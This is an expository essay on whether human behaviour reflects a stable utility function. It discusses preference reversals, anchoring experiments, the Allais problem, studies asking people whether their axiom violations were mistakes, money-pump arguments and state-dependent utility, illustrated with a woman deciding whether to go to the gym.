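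Someone who doubts that people have a single utility function can still accept that some of a person's choices are settled. Suppose that everything a woman thinks and feels about exercise narrows *V*, its benefit to her, only to between 8 and 40 units. She would go to the gym if a visit took 5 units of effort, but not if it took 50. At 10 units, nothing about her determines in advance whether she would go. She could tell her doctor that exercise is worth the effort, then stay at home that evening, without being wrong either time.

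### Prices that contradict choices

The classic evidence comes from three gambling experiments with 261 male undergraduates, reported in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971). In each pair of bets, one offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. The students chose one bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

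In a hypothetical example, bet A gives a 90% chance of £10 and bet B gives a 30% chance of £30, so each pays £9 on average. A student might choose A over B, but price A at £8 and B at £12. If she prefers £12 to £8, no single utility function can produce all these answers, because she ranks A higher when choosing but B higher when pricing.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To price a bet, people start from the prize and adjust downwards for everything else, so the size of the prize has the most influence. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the prize matters less. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

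Someone who believes in stable preferences can reply that the student really prefers A and is just bad at pricing. That fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation quite well. The reply is harder to make when neither way of asking looks like the distorted one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Some received the mug and said at what prices they would sell it, while others said at what prices they would rather have the money than a mug. Both groups were choosing between a mug and money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't tell us which of the two values is distorted.

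### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. They asked each student whether she would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, which is unrelated to the product's worth. They then asked for the most she would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

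Students whose digits were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the rest. The table shows the average offers from the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

| | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest digits | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Highest digits | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The students with the highest digits offered more for the trackball than those with the lowest digits offered for the keyboard. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* points out that the digits are random, so we can assume that both groups had the same tastes and knew the same amount about wine.

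The students might have been trying to guess the market price, so in later experiments Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price, and played people a sample first. They asked some of the 132 participants whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question about 50 cents. Across nine rounds with real payments, people who had been asked about 50 cents demanded 60 cents on average, while those asked about 10 cents demanded 40, and the gap did not close with experience. Their prices were again in a sensible order, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute.

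Ariely and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that people treat their earlier answers as precedents. Imagine a student who could accept any value from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she could say yes or no. If she happens to say yes, she must then value the ordinary bottle at $25 or more, and the rare bottle at more than that. An experiment with three different noises supports this account. All 44 participants considered offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, some in rising order and others in falling order. For the last noise, those who had started at 90 cents demanded 63 cents and those who had started at 10 demanded 45, so the first figure mattered more than the most recent one.

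Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence of a stable goal. Someone who remembered all her past choices and kept new ones consistent with them would pass the test that Choi and colleagues gave to Dutch adults. Her choices would fit a utility function, but an accident could have determined which one. No further data on her alone would reveal this. To detect it, researchers have to vary something irrelevant before people make their first choice, then compare the groups.

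The size of the effect is in dispute. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Another team reported failing to replicate the original results, but Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that the team's results were entirely consistent with them. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 results on how an initial number influences judgements of all kinds. The overall effect was large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but smaller or absent when the number was random or when people had money at stake. Both conditions held in the experiment with the six products, so its threefold differences are probably a poor guide to how far people's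 valuations usually move.

The noise experiments also suggest that some preferences are firmer than others. In one, 90 students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, and the arbitrary number that had moved their prices had no detectable effect on the ranking. But when 59 people in Berkeley traded the noise against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, an arbitrary number did affect their choices. Those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162. People seem surer about which of two things is worse than about the rate at which they would trade one for the other. The woman deciding about the gym has to make the second kind of comparison, weighing an evening's effort against a later benefit.

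### Preferences formed by asking and choosing

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review work from psychology, economics and sociology and argue that asking people what they want can help create the preference they report. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Choosing can have a similar effect, as people often value an option more highly after picking it, mainly when their preference was weak or uncertain to begin with.

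Preferences also form over longer periods. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube recommendations. They propose treating preferences as layers, from passing urges to lasting values, that change as people interact with each other and with technology.

If they are right, the doctor cannot check the woman's goal by asking about it again in different words, since each question may affect the answer. But changing preferences do not show that she has no utility function, because she could have a different one each week. It's also hard to tell whether the listener acquired a new taste over the weekend or discovered music she would always have loved. The coffee mugs are better evidence for the sceptical view, because the two groups faced the same options at the same time and nothing shows which valuation was right.

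### Following a rule or pursuing a goal

People's behaviour can look purposeful even if they have no stored goal. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who disagreed with Caplan about addiction, describes a robot that rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at anything that registers as blue. A spectator would say it wants to rid the world of blue. But suppose a grey projector casts a blue hologram into the room. The robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it starts firing at yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. The robot is just following a rule about what to do when its camera registers blue, and the goal is the spectator's summary of what that rule achieves in ordinary surroundings.

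Alexander thinks that some human urges are only tendencies, not real preferences. A dieter may feel drawn to the cookie in front of him, but have no wish to press a button that would move a cookie from the shop to his stomach. He would happily press a button that removed the urge. Alexander sees something closer to a real preference in a boy who wants to be an astronaut. The boy would press a button that made him one, and would avoid a button that removed his ambition, because then he would never become an astronaut.

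This test seems to favour the woman's stated goal. She would probably press a button that removed her reluctance to leave the sofa, but not one that removed her wish to be fit. Still, no such buttons exist, and what she says about them is one more answer she puts together when asked.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast between really having a goal and only appearing to have one. In his view, having beliefs and goals just means being something whose behaviour we can reliably predict by assuming it has them. We can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and will choose good moves, even if we know nothing about its program. On this view, it is wrong to say that the robot wants less blue in the world, because that description stops predicting what the robot does once the hologram appears.

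People pass Dennett's test far more often than the robot does, so he has a good answer to anyone who says people have no goals. But his answer doesn't give each person a single utility function. The woman's stated goal predicts that she will join a gym, make plans and perhaps pay for something to push her to go, while a taste for comfort predicts what she does on Monday evening. If neither description predicts everything, the test gives us no reason to call one of them the true one. Dennett accepts something similar about beliefs. He imagines a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents in change. The boy has made a mistake, but there may be no fact about which false belief he held.

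Kaj Sotala makes a more practical objection in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010). Sotala accepts that a sufficiently complicated utility function could describe anyone's preferences, but doubts that it is the most useful description. Such a function leaves out where a person's wants come from, why they change, and why she hesitates before choosing.

Sotala describes an alternative, decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention shifts between the possible consequences of her options. Each consequence she considers adds support for or against an option, and she acts when the support for one option reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher for important decisions, so she thinks about them longer. As an action gets closer, she pays more attention to its consequences,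 and her attention to the unpleasant ones rises faster than her attention to the pleasant ones.

That last feature could explain why the woman drops her plan. Suppose, as before, that a visit takes 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit. On Sunday she weights both by 0.5, so the visit is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. By Monday evening she weights the effort by 1 but the benefit by only 0.55, so the visit is worth 0.55 × 10 − 6 = −0.5, and she tends to stay at home.

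However, this explanation still uses a fixed 10 and a fixed 6. Sotala points out that decision field theory, at least in its 1993 version, assumes that payoffs never change, and suspects that the truth is even further from classical decision theory. When a commenter objected that economists predict a good deal by assuming that people respond sensibly to incentives, Sotala agreed that utility functions can be a useful simplified model in some situations. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that the model describes how people think than to stop using it.

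### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists accept that people's choices depend on irrelevant details, but still want to measure what is good for people by their own standards. They usually treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this method assumes an "inner rational agent", a chooser inside each person who never makes errors but has to act through faulty human psychology. They object that economists never explain how this agent would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

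Their main example comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*. In a cafeteria, customers tend to choose whichever food is displayed most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein want the manager to arrange the food so that customers are better off by their own judgement. They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

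Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary customer, Joe, and a "SuperReasoner" who has all these advantages but is otherwise just like Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cream cake. He could rank the two if there were a formula for turning these facts into a ranking, but neither economics nor decision theory gives any reason to think there must be one. Without one, he may conclude that neither option is better and take whichever is at the front because he feels inclined to. His choice then depends on the display even though he has made no error. So removing all of Joe's mistakes might not leave a stable preference for the manager to satisfy.

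They make a related objection to how some economists correct choices between gambles. When people overvalue small chances, as prospect theory describes, these economists treat them as having misjudged the odds and recalculate their preferences using the true probabilities. But experimenters usually tell people the odds, and someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will say so if asked. Her choice departs from expected utility theory, but that doesn't mean she holds a false belief.

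One defence of the method comes from Daniel Hausman, the philosopher who argued that choices alone cannot reveal preferences. He says that a preference is a judgement that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Like other judgements, it can rest on inattention or a false belief, and we can correct it without imagining a second person inside the first. This answers the charge that talk of mistaken preferences makes no sense, but it doesn't fill the gap that SuperReasoner exposes, because Hausman accepts that sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options.

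The economists Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker give a more practical reply. They consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about health risks contradict each other. They admit that the existence of "true underlying preferences" is controversial, but say it is the best assumption they can think of when someone has to decide with poor data.

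Infante and colleagues accept tidying up the patient's answers so that the doctor can use them, and compare it to recording one home address for someone who has two. They object only to the claim that the patient had these tidied preferences all along. They also accept that some choices are clear mistakes. For instance, if competing companies sell exactly the same energy, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the pricing confuses her has presumably made a mistake.

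If the woman has forgotten the eight sessions that made her feel better, correcting her memory is like showing the customer a cheaper tariff. If she knows all the facts and how much she values exercise is still unsettled, her case is like the cake, and there is no mistake to correct. The criticism shows that economists cannot assume people have a hidden preference, but not that people never have one.

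### Whether inconsistent people can be exploited

A well-known argument for acquiring a consistent utility function, even if people start without one, is that others could otherwise exploit them. The student who prefers bet A to bet B but prices A at £8 and B at £12 is vulnerable if she will buy or sell at those prices. A dealer sells her B for £12, lets her swap it for A, and then buys A from her for £8. She again has no bet but is £4 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a "money pump". It would not work on someone who ranked A, B and sums of money by one stable utility function, because she would never accept a series of trades that left her with the same things and less money.

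A commenter asked Sotala why nobody has got rich by exploiting people in this way, and answered that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. Infante and colleagues make the same point more generally. A person who never exchanges anything is safe from money pumps, but no ranking explains what she does, because she keeps whichever she starts with, a mug or money. A committee of subagents with vetoes would be safe for much the same reason. But a person who refused every trade would also miss trades that she clearly wanted to make.

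The argument therefore gives the student a good reason to change at least one of her answers if she expects to meet such a dealer, but it doesn't determine which one. Lowering her price for B or choosing B over A could stop the dealer. Becoming consistent wouldn't show that she had discovered what she wanted all along. Ariely's students could protect themselves by sticking to their first answers, even if those answers came from their social security numbers. If rationality did require SuperReasoner to rank the cake against the fruit, he would have to make up a ranking that nobody could have found in Joe beforehand.

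It is also doubtful that losing money reliably makes people consistent in practice. The New England gym members were slow to cancel, and even experienced payday borrowers seemed to borrow more than they wanted to. A dealer who took all the student's money in an afternoon might teach her faster, because she would see her answers contradict each other within minutes. She would then have to decide which answers, if any, were mistakes.

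## Whether people regard their own inconsistent choices as mistakes

Suppose a student chooses bet A over bet B but puts a higher price on B. We could show her the contradiction and ask which answer, if either, was a mistake. Her reply would help us decide between explanations of the inconsistency. If she misjudged the bets, she should want to change an answer. If she cares about something that the standard theory leaves out, she should defend both. If different wants guide her at different times, her reply may depend on when we ask. If she has no settled ranking of the bets, it may depend on how we ask.

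The economist Itzhak Gilboa turned this idea into a test of rationality. According to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), he counts behaviour as rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing it analysed. Even Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes choices that break the usual axioms, expected people to correct most such choices once they noticed the violation.

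### The Allais problem

In May 1952 Leonard Savage presented his axioms at a conference in Paris. Over lunch the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices, between Gambles 1 and 2 and between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
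| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. No utility function over sums of money fits both answers. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of *a*, and $2,500,000 a utility of *b*. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

*a* > 0.1*b* + 0.89*a*, or 0.11*a* > 0.1*b*.

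Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means the opposite, that 0.1*b* > 0.11*a*. Savage had broken one of his own axioms, which is related to the independence axiom.

He later noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks within each pair, so only tickets 1 to 11 should affect his choice. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. He preferred $500,000 outright to ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error. But he admitted he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first answers.

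Allais thought those first answers were reasonable, and one can defend them by appealing to regret. Suppose a person learns only how much she has won, not which ticket she drew. If she picks Gamble 2 and wins nothing, she knows that she gave up a guaranteed $500,000. If she picks Gamble 4 and wins nothing, she can tell herself that Gamble 3 would probably have paid nothing too, since 89 of the 90 losing tickets lose in both. If she minds knowing that she gave up $500,000, the payouts on tickets 12 to 100 matter after all, because they determine whether she can know this when she wins nothing.

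### Changing people's minds in both directions

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais problem, showed them an argument against the answers they had given, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a larger replication by Humphrey and Kruse that reached the same conclusion.

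In that experiment, 147 people chose between gambles for real money, and 60 of them at first broke the axiom. Those 60 read an argument like Savage's, and 32 switched to answers that obeyed the axiom. The 87 who had obeyed it read a defence of Allais's position, and 31 switched to the answers Allais defended. Another 2 of the 87 switched to breaking the axiom in the opposite way, by taking the riskier gamble in the first pair and the safer one in the second. The number of people breaking the axiom therefore barely changed, from 60 to 61.

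Each argument persuaded many of the people who read it, so a person's revised answer partly reflects which argument she has just read. But people also seem readier to give up an inconsistency when they can find no reason for it. Before people read the arguments, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one, which nobody seems to have a good defence for. Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the opposite one.

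### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had people confront their own earlier answers instead of arguing with participants themselves. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first decided which of several rules they wanted to follow. For example, a participant who endorsed transitivity agreed that if she chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could give her A rather than C without asking. If she did not endorse it, she would choose between A and C herself. Any of these decisions could determine her payment.

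Some people might endorse any rule that a researcher shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of each rule as a control. For example, one reversed rule gives C rather than A to someone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants endorsed the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had picked these choices because earlier participants had often broken the rules when making them. Endorsing a rule did not make participants more likely to follow it. They broke rules 30% of the time when they had endorsed them and 24% of the time when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

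Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way whenever the same two options come up | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
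| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both does not change your choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: pick the lottery with the better chance of reaching each level of prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. But some of the changes probably reflect a general willingness to go along with rules. When people's choices conflicted with a reversed rule, they still changed the choices to fit it 20% of the time, though they dropped the rule more often (35%).

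The conflicts that people left unresolved are hard to interpret. Dominance was the most popular rule, endorsed by 90%, yet people corrected violations of it least often. It seems unlikely that they wanted to follow the rule and deliberately chose worse lotteries. They may not have understood the explanation, or may have been tired of revising. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to make a choice themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

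The result is weakest for independence, the rule that the Allais problem tests. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people, who revised their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with it and to fit its reverse in 31% of conflicts with that. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that online participants paid less attention. But Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original laboratory data, accounting for some people contributing many violations, and found clear evidence for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, that people were more willing to correct violations of the standard rule than of its reverse.

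Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. Those who had endorsed and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. This difference is in the same direction as the original result, but most violations went uncorrected. 51% of participants had also endorsed the reversed rule, which suggests that many did not understand what they were agreeing to.

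Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, made the independence axiom easier to understand by breaking it into six simple parts, which they tested on 596 Cornell students making hypothetical choices about retirement investments. When two answers conflicted, a student said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions or differently, and could then change either answer. The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised inconsistent answers 46% of the time and consistent ones only 1.9% of the time, so they were not simply changing whatever the researchers asked about.

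By the end of the second session, these students showed 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%, and 5.3% of the possible violations of transitivity, down from 38.1%. Inconsistencies did not fall at all for a part of the independence axiom that rules out certain kinds of regret. Most of the students' behaviour therefore supports Savage, but they still held on to the type of reason that a defender of Allais would give.

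### A reason to choose the worse lottery

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design so that such reasons could play a larger role. One choice they gave participants, again presented using 100 tickets, was between these two lotteries.

| | Tickets 1–18 | Tickets 19–38 | Tickets 39–80 | Tickets 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
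| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42% chance of €9, and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance, so the dominance rule favours Lottery 1, which pays €9.78 on average compared with €9.42 for Lottery 2. But a person who picks Lottery 1 and draws one of the last 20 tickets gets nothing and sees that she would have won €30 with Lottery 2. The most she can miss out on by picking Lottery 2 is €21.

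Whether this justifies picking Lottery 2 depends on how her regret grows. With Lottery 1 she misses €30 on 20 tickets and €9 on 18, an average of €7.62. With Lottery 2 she misses €21 on 20 tickets and €9 on 42, an average of €7.98. If her regret is proportional to the amount she misses, Lottery 1 is still better. But suppose it grows with the square of that amount, so that missing €30 is much more than three times as bad as missing €9. The average squares are

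Lottery 1: 0.2 × 30² + 0.18 × 9² = 194.58

Lottery 2: 0.2 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² = 122.22.

If she counts each unit of this squared regret as a loss of one cent, Lottery 1 is worth 9.78 − 1.95 = €7.83 to her and Lottery 2 is worth 9.42 − 1.22 = €8.20. She can therefore understand the odds perfectly and still pick the dominated lottery. In an earlier experiment, with amounts in pounds and a third as large, 42% of 90 people picked it. Such regret can also lead people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because what they might miss changes with the options on offer.

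Herweg and colleagues recruited 349 people in Bonn and based their main analysis on 237 of them. They left out the reversed rules, called each standard rule a "choice assistant", and showed which sums in the two lotteries belonged to the same tickets. All participants could revise any of their decisions, even if they had rejected a rule or had never broken it. On average, participants endorsed 61% of the four rules. Endorsement ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence.

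A violation counted as a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the rule and endorsed it at the end, and as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it at the end. Each of the 237 people faced four rules, making 948 cases. In 59% of cases the person did not break the rule, and another 16% were too unclear to classify. Of the remaining 240 cases, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Dominance was the exception, with roughly as many mistakes as intentional violations.

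### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which people the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only among people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues also excluded people who had rejected the rule from the start, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 13% for dominance and between 43% and 63% for the other three.

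Leaving these people out hides principled objections, but including them may exaggerate how common such objections are. A participant who declines a "choice assistant" may simply like making her own decisions. If she then breaks the rule and clicks through the revision stage without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues classify her violation as intentional. If she endorses the rule but otherwise does the same, they classify it as unclear. Inattention can therefore add to their count of intentional violations but not of mistakes. They reply that people changed their minds about the rule during the experiment in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. So some people did turn against a rule after seeing their own choices, but most of the intentional cases involved no change of mind.

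How the lotteries are displayed seems to matter less. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each lottery's prizes and odds without showing what the other lottery would have paid. For transitivity, consistency and branch independence, 71% to 87% of the violations they could classify were still intentional. Nobody picked a dominated lottery in this format, but the lists both made the better lottery obvious and hid the reason for regret, and either could explain the result.

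Herweg and colleagues suspect that the standard rules looked more attractive beside the absurd reversed ones, which would help explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed more of the standard rules. Nobody has yet tested the effect of removing only the reversed rules.

The experiments also tested different rules under similar names. Nielsen and Rehbeck use "consistency" to mean giving the same answer when asked the same question twice, and hardly anyone would defend breaking that rule. Herweg and colleagues use it to mean treating two lotteries as equivalent if they offer the same prizes with the same odds, even if different tickets win those prizes. Someone who cares about what she might have won has a reason to treat such lotteries differently.

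Whether a violation is a mistake seems to depend less on which axiom a person breaks than on whether she has a reason to break it in that case. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better, so anyone who chose in a circle had probably not been paying attention. Herweg and colleagues picked lotteries in which regret could lead someone to choose in a circle on purpose. It's not surprising that people corrected themselves more often in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

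### Whether a revised choice deserves more weight

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's revised choices reflect their preferences better than their original ones, because people have strictly more information when they revise. They can see the rule, their choices and the conflict between them at once. Benjamin and colleagues make a similar assumption, and compare their method to the philosophical idea of adjusting one's principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

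This seems right when a person has overlooked something. If she picks a lottery without noticing that the other has a better chance of every prize, and switches as soon as she sees this, we have little reason to respect her original choice. Benjamin and colleagues provide the best evidence of this kind, because their students rarely changed answers that were already consistent, and the improvement was still there weeks later.

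A changed choice is less clearly the correction of a mistake when the person had all the facts the first time. Savage learned nothing new about the gambles. He changed his mind because he found a way of looking at them that made tickets 12 to 100 seem irrelevant, and people who read Allais's case found another way that made those tickets matter. If people construct their preferences as they choose, Savage and these readers may have formed a preference they didn't have before, rather than corrected a mistake.

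More careful thought does not reliably lead people to favour the axioms either. In their online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. When their choices conflicted with the independence axiom, people who scored below average changed their choices to fit it in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if careful thinkers tended to adopt Savage's view. But these are only correlations, and people who do badly on such puzzles may also be more willing to defer to a rule.

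We could instead ask people how confident they are in their choices, but this has a similar problem. Bernheim and colleagues found that judging choices by people's confidence implies that a lack of caution about small gambles is the error. But comparing the same choices with riskless puzzles implies that the error is being cautious.

Even when a person is right to revise her choices, someone else may not be able to revise them for her. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a policymaker might help a person who wants to obey independence by giving her an option that fits the axiom, even if she would not have chosen it. But Dietrich and colleagues point out that the policymaker would also need to know which of her choices to change, and can't learn this from the inconsistency alone. Savage knew that he should give up Gamble 4 only because he preferred $500,000 to ten chances in eleven of winning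 $2,500,000. Someone who made the same two initial choices but had the opposite preference should keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

### From lotteries to the gym

Like the woman's evenings at home, the lottery experiments show a gap between what people endorse and what they do. But the participants often hadn't noticed that they were breaking a rule, and they could correct their choices with a click. The woman already knows that she planned to go to the gym, and correcting her choice on Monday evening means getting up and going.

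Another difference is that a dieter who eats cake every night breaks no axiom, even if he thinks each time that he is making a mistake. His choices conflict with his judgement but not with each other, so researchers have no inconsistent pair to show him. They can instead ask him about his judgement directly, as Allcott and colleagues did when they asked payday borrowers whether they wanted help to avoid borrowing again.

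For the woman, the closest equivalent to the Allais problem involves a rule called stationarity, which says that delaying two rewards by the same amount should not change which one a person prefers. Present bias leads people to break this rule. Humphrey and Meickmann presented people with arguments about it and reported results similar to those for the Allais problem. If these results hold, people who are shown that their choices conflict with their plans will not always side with the plan.

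Their answer may also depend on when we ask. If we show the woman the conflict on Sunday, she will probably call Monday's choice the mistake, but if we wait until Monday evening, she may say that the plan was too ambitious. Benjamin and colleagues warn that when temptation is close, people may revise their choices away from what they would want on reflection.

If someone plans on Sunday to make a visit on Monday evening and then stays at home, waiting until Tuesday to judge the choice would not settle whether it was a mistake. Suppose she was right to stay at home, because she had slept badly and the visit would have taken more effort than it was worth. Had she gone, the effort would be over by Tuesday and the benefit would just be arriving, so she might well wish she had gone. To judge the choice fairly, she has to count both the effort and the benefit in full. She could ask herself whether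 she would want to go next Monday if she were just as tired, but then she would be judging as she does on Sundays, when she makes her plans.

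## Whether behaviour alone can separate goals from errors

People's verdicts on their own choices depend partly on when and how we ask, so an observer might prefer to watch what they do. But economists have found cases where two very different accounts of a person's goals, beliefs and mistakes fit his behaviour equally well, however long we watch. Two machine learning researchers went further and proved that, unless we assume something about how a person makes mistakes, any goals at all fit everything he does.

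### Bets that fit two sets of beliefs

We could check whether the woman doubts that exercise will work for her by offering her bets on it. Suppose a bet pays £*a* if exercise works for her and £*b* if it doesn't. The table compares two women who might take it.

| | Chance she gives to exercise working | Value of £1 if it works | Value of £1 if it doesn't | Expected utility of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
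| Anna | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 × 2*a* + 1/2 × *b* = *a* + *b*/2 |
| Beth | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 × *a* + 1/3 × *b* = 2/3 × (*a* + *b*/2) |

Anna values money more if exercise works, perhaps because she would be fit enough to enjoy spending it. Every bet is worth 1.5 times as much to her as to Beth, so they rank all bets in the same order, and their choices between bets of this kind can't show that they disagree about the odds.

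Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that the same trick works for any utility maximiser. Let *p* be the probability she gives to some state of the world, and *u* the utility of what she gets in it. For any other positive probability *q*,

*p* × *u* = *q* × (*p*/*q* × *u*).

We can therefore replace her beliefs with almost any others, as long as we also adjust how much she values outcomes in each state.

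Savage's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the probabilities it derives are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same to a person in every state. Choices can't confirm this assumption, because Anna and Beth make the same choices and both obey Savage's axioms.

With two currencies, it isn't clear which outcomes should count as worth the same. *State-Dependent Utilities* gives an example with two possible states, one in which a euro is worth one dollar and one in which it is worth half a dollar. A person's bets in dollars suggest that she thinks the two rates are equally likely. If we look at her bets in euros instead, and assume that a euro is always worth the same to her, we will conclude that she thinks the higher rate is twice as likely as the lower one.

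The best-known illustration goes back to Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) develops a version in which the wife of a surgeon, Mr Smith, faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. His bets may mislead her, because he might value money differently if she died.

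Sometimes we can tell from a person's bets alone that they don't reliably reveal his beliefs. Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and £*x* is worth *x* to him if she lives but only √*x* if she dies. He can bet on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is £100, he picks the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is £9, he bets on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 is less than 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. The beliefs we would infer from his bets change with the size of the prize, so we know not to trust that inference. But if her death halved the value of money to him, his bets would be consistent, and we would wrongly infer that he gave her a two in three chance of surviving.

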